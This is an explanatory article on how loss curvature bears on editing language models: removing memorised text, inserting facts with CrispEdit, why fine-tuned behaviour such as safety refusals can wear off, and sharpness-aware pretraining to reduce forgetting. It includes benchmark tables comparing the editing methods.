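As a way to remove memorised text, the curvature edit does well on average, since OLMo-2 7B recited only 3.4% of the test passages exactly afterwards. The averaging argument predicts that it should work less well on much-repeated text. Merullo and colleagues published samples of how the edited models continue some familiar lines:

| Familiar text | 7B model after the edit | 1B model after the edit |
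|---|---|---|
| Preamble of the US Constitution | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "And they all lived happily ever after" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" | Unchanged | The dog becomes a "lazy gray dog" |
| The witches' chant in *Macbeth* | Repeats "toil and trouble" and loses the next line | Repeats "double toil and trouble" and loses the next line |
| First sentence of *Harry Potter* | Puts Privet Drive in London | Moves the Dursleys to a village called Barnsley |

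The preamble is presumably one of the most widely copied passages in English, so its survival fits the prediction. But this is only an anecdote. The samples show 50 characters of each continuation, which in this case is five words. The preamble also survived SVD truncation and BalancedSubnet in both models, so it may simply be hard to dislodge by any method. And one sample points the other way. The stock sentence explaining that "Lorem Ipsum" is dummy text must appear on a great many web pages, yet the edited 7B model no longer produced it. (Filters may have removed much of it from the training data.)

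OLMo-2's training data are public, so researchers could test the prediction properly. They could take several hundred passages that the model recites, count how often each occurs in the data, and see whether the share that survives the edit rises with the count. The passages would need to be equally long and equally predictable to another model, because frequently repeated text is often formulaic. Repeating the test with SVD truncation would show whether repetition protects text from the curvature edit in particular. A stronger experiment would add new passages to the training data 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, choosing the number for each passage at random, so that the groups would differ systematically only in the number of repetitions.

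Famous works are likely to be quoted on many websites, so if the prediction is right, the edit would be least reliable on some of the texts that people most want to remove because of copyright claims.

Merullo and colleagues warn that removed text may also come back after further training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which further training on harmless data can partly undo earlier changes to a model and bring back abilities that developers had removed.

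The edit also damages arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, and Goodfire asks whether developers could restore these abilities by retraining the model afterwards. That retraining might also restore some of the memorised text, so anyone who tried it would need to repeat the recitation tests on the retrained model.

### Adding new facts in flat directions

If general abilities depend little on flat directions, a developer should be able to change a model along those directions without harming them. CrispEdit, the method that Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on this idea to teach a model new facts. It looks for weights that fit the new facts, subject to a limit on the harm to existing abilities:

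½ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ε

Here Δ is the change in the weights, G is the Gauss-Newton matrix averaged over text that represents the abilities to protect, and ε is the harm the developer will tolerate. Using G in place of the Hessian avoids the assumption that training had reached a minimum.

CrispEdit approximates G with K-FAC and removes the sharp part of every update during fine-tuning. In the earlier example with curvature masses of 36, 9, 4 and 1, a 90% threshold would block changes to the first two components and allow changes to the last two. The curvature edit with the same threshold would delete the last two.

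Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of three collections of facts. Another language model judged whether the edited model's answers were acceptable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one collection, ZsRE. "With format" means the prompt set up a question-and-answer format.

| Method | New facts, with format | New facts, question alone | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Word problems (GSM8K) |
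|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit taught the model the most facts. Across the three collections, the model's scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than 1% on average, although its score on one of them, a set of science questions, fell by 3 to 4 points each time. CrispEdit took about four minutes to make the edits in the table, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

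AlphaEdit is the most informative comparison because it also restricts changes to supposedly safe directions, but it chooses them from the layer's inputs alone. In K-FAC's terms, it uses the activation eigenvalues μ but not the gradient eigenvalues λ. Ikram and colleagues prove that the directions it treats as perfectly safe are a subset of those with zero curvature. AlphaEdit therefore has fewer directions in which to store new facts, and they argue that it has to loosen its restriction to fit them in, which harms the model's other abilities.

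Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer, without using curvature, preserved the model's other abilities as well as CrispEdit did, but taught it fewer facts. On the WikiBigEdit collection, however, the model edited with CrispEdit got only 28.4% of the new facts right when it saw the question alone, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit.

The results support the same picture as the curvature edit, since many general abilities survive both deleting flat components and writing into them. CrispEdit also shows that a model can store specific facts in flat directions, as the averaging argument suggests. A variant for edits that arrive in batches uses this argument. After each batch, it adds the new facts to the data used to estimate curvature, so that the directions holding them no longer look flat and later batches are less likely to overwrite them.

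CrispEdit's result seems to conflict with this picture. It changed Llama along flat directions without lowering its GSM8K score, whereas the curvature edit badly damaged OLMo-2's arithmetic. The experiments used different models and edited different matrices, but the size of the change may matter more. The curvature edit sets whole components to zero, while fine-tuning may shift each of them only a little. There are also so many flat directions that adding 3,000 facts might leave most of what the model already stores there unchanged. It would help to test whether CrispEdit makes a model forget rare facts or memorised passages more than common facts, which the five tests of general ability were not designed to detect.

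The curvature estimate needs little data. CrispEdit still protected the model's abilities when Ikram and colleagues estimated curvature from only 100 text samples, but removing the projection did serious harm.

### Why narrow training wears off

Curvature may also help to explain why later training undoes some changes so easily. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studied this in 2026 with Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model and then trained it again on its original kind of data, measuring how each step of this second phase changed the loss on the fine-tuning data. For a step Δ, the change is approximately

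g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is positive when the step pushes directly against what the model learned in fine-tuning. The second depends on curvature and can raise the loss even when the first is zero.

The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning data in a mixture with ordinary pretraining text. As that share increased, the curvature term mattered more, and curvature along the direction of the later updates rose steadily. Ordinary text can therefore erase a fine-tuned behaviour without opposing it.

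This matters for safety fine-tuning, which often uses a fairly narrow set of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. If the result holds for larger models, a customer who later trains the model on harmless data could accidentally weaken its refusals, even after checking that the new data don't conflict with the safety training. Developers already know that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reduces forgetting, and lower curvature would be one reason why. But Pythia-70M has about a hundredth as many weights as OLMo-2 7B, so the size of the effect in a modern chatbot could be quite different.

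A model's refusals of harmful requests may be recoverable after fine-tuning weakens them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep much the same loss landscape for harmful content, and infers that their safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the weights instead of disappearing. Its method uses curvature to raise the loss on harmful outputs again while preserving what the model learned from the new task.

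### Training models to forget less

Developers can also make a model flatter before anyone fine-tunes it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic rule, ½λs², to the pretraining loss. By this rule, halving the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning would halve the forgetting.

They trained models of 20 to 150 million weights with either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimiser, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. They then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. In one case, they trained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. Loss on the original data rose by about 0.5 for the AdamW model but only 0.1 for the SAM model, an 80% smaller rise. If both models moved the same distance during fine-tuning, the quadratic rule would put the curvature along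 that path five times higher for the AdamW model.

SAM led to less forgetting even though its models had similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. It also did so when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning by SAM probably doesn't explain the difference. The gap between SAM and AdamW grew with longer training, because the AdamW models became more fragile.

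Using SAM throughout pretraining roughly doubles the compute needed, so they also tried using it only near the end. They took an OLMo-2 1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. The resulting model lost 31% less benchmark performance than one trained with the standard recipe after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after its weights were rounded to 4 bits each to save memory.

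Two simpler changes to training also reduced forgetting: a higher learning rate and a shorter final phase in which the learning rate falls. For a 60-million-weight model, pretraining loss was lowest when this phase took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest setting tested. Choosing the settings that give the best pretrained model may therefore lead to a worse model after fine-tuning.

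Curvature was better at predicting which models would forget less than at predicting how much they would forget. The quadratic rule usually overestimated the forgetting that Watts and colleagues measured. Their main measure, the pretraining loss, reflects both recited text and general skills, so a flatter model might also be less likely to forget memorised passages. Protecting what a model learned in pretraining does not make later safety training last. That would require the loss on the safety data to be flat, which developers could try to achieve by using SAM during safety training.
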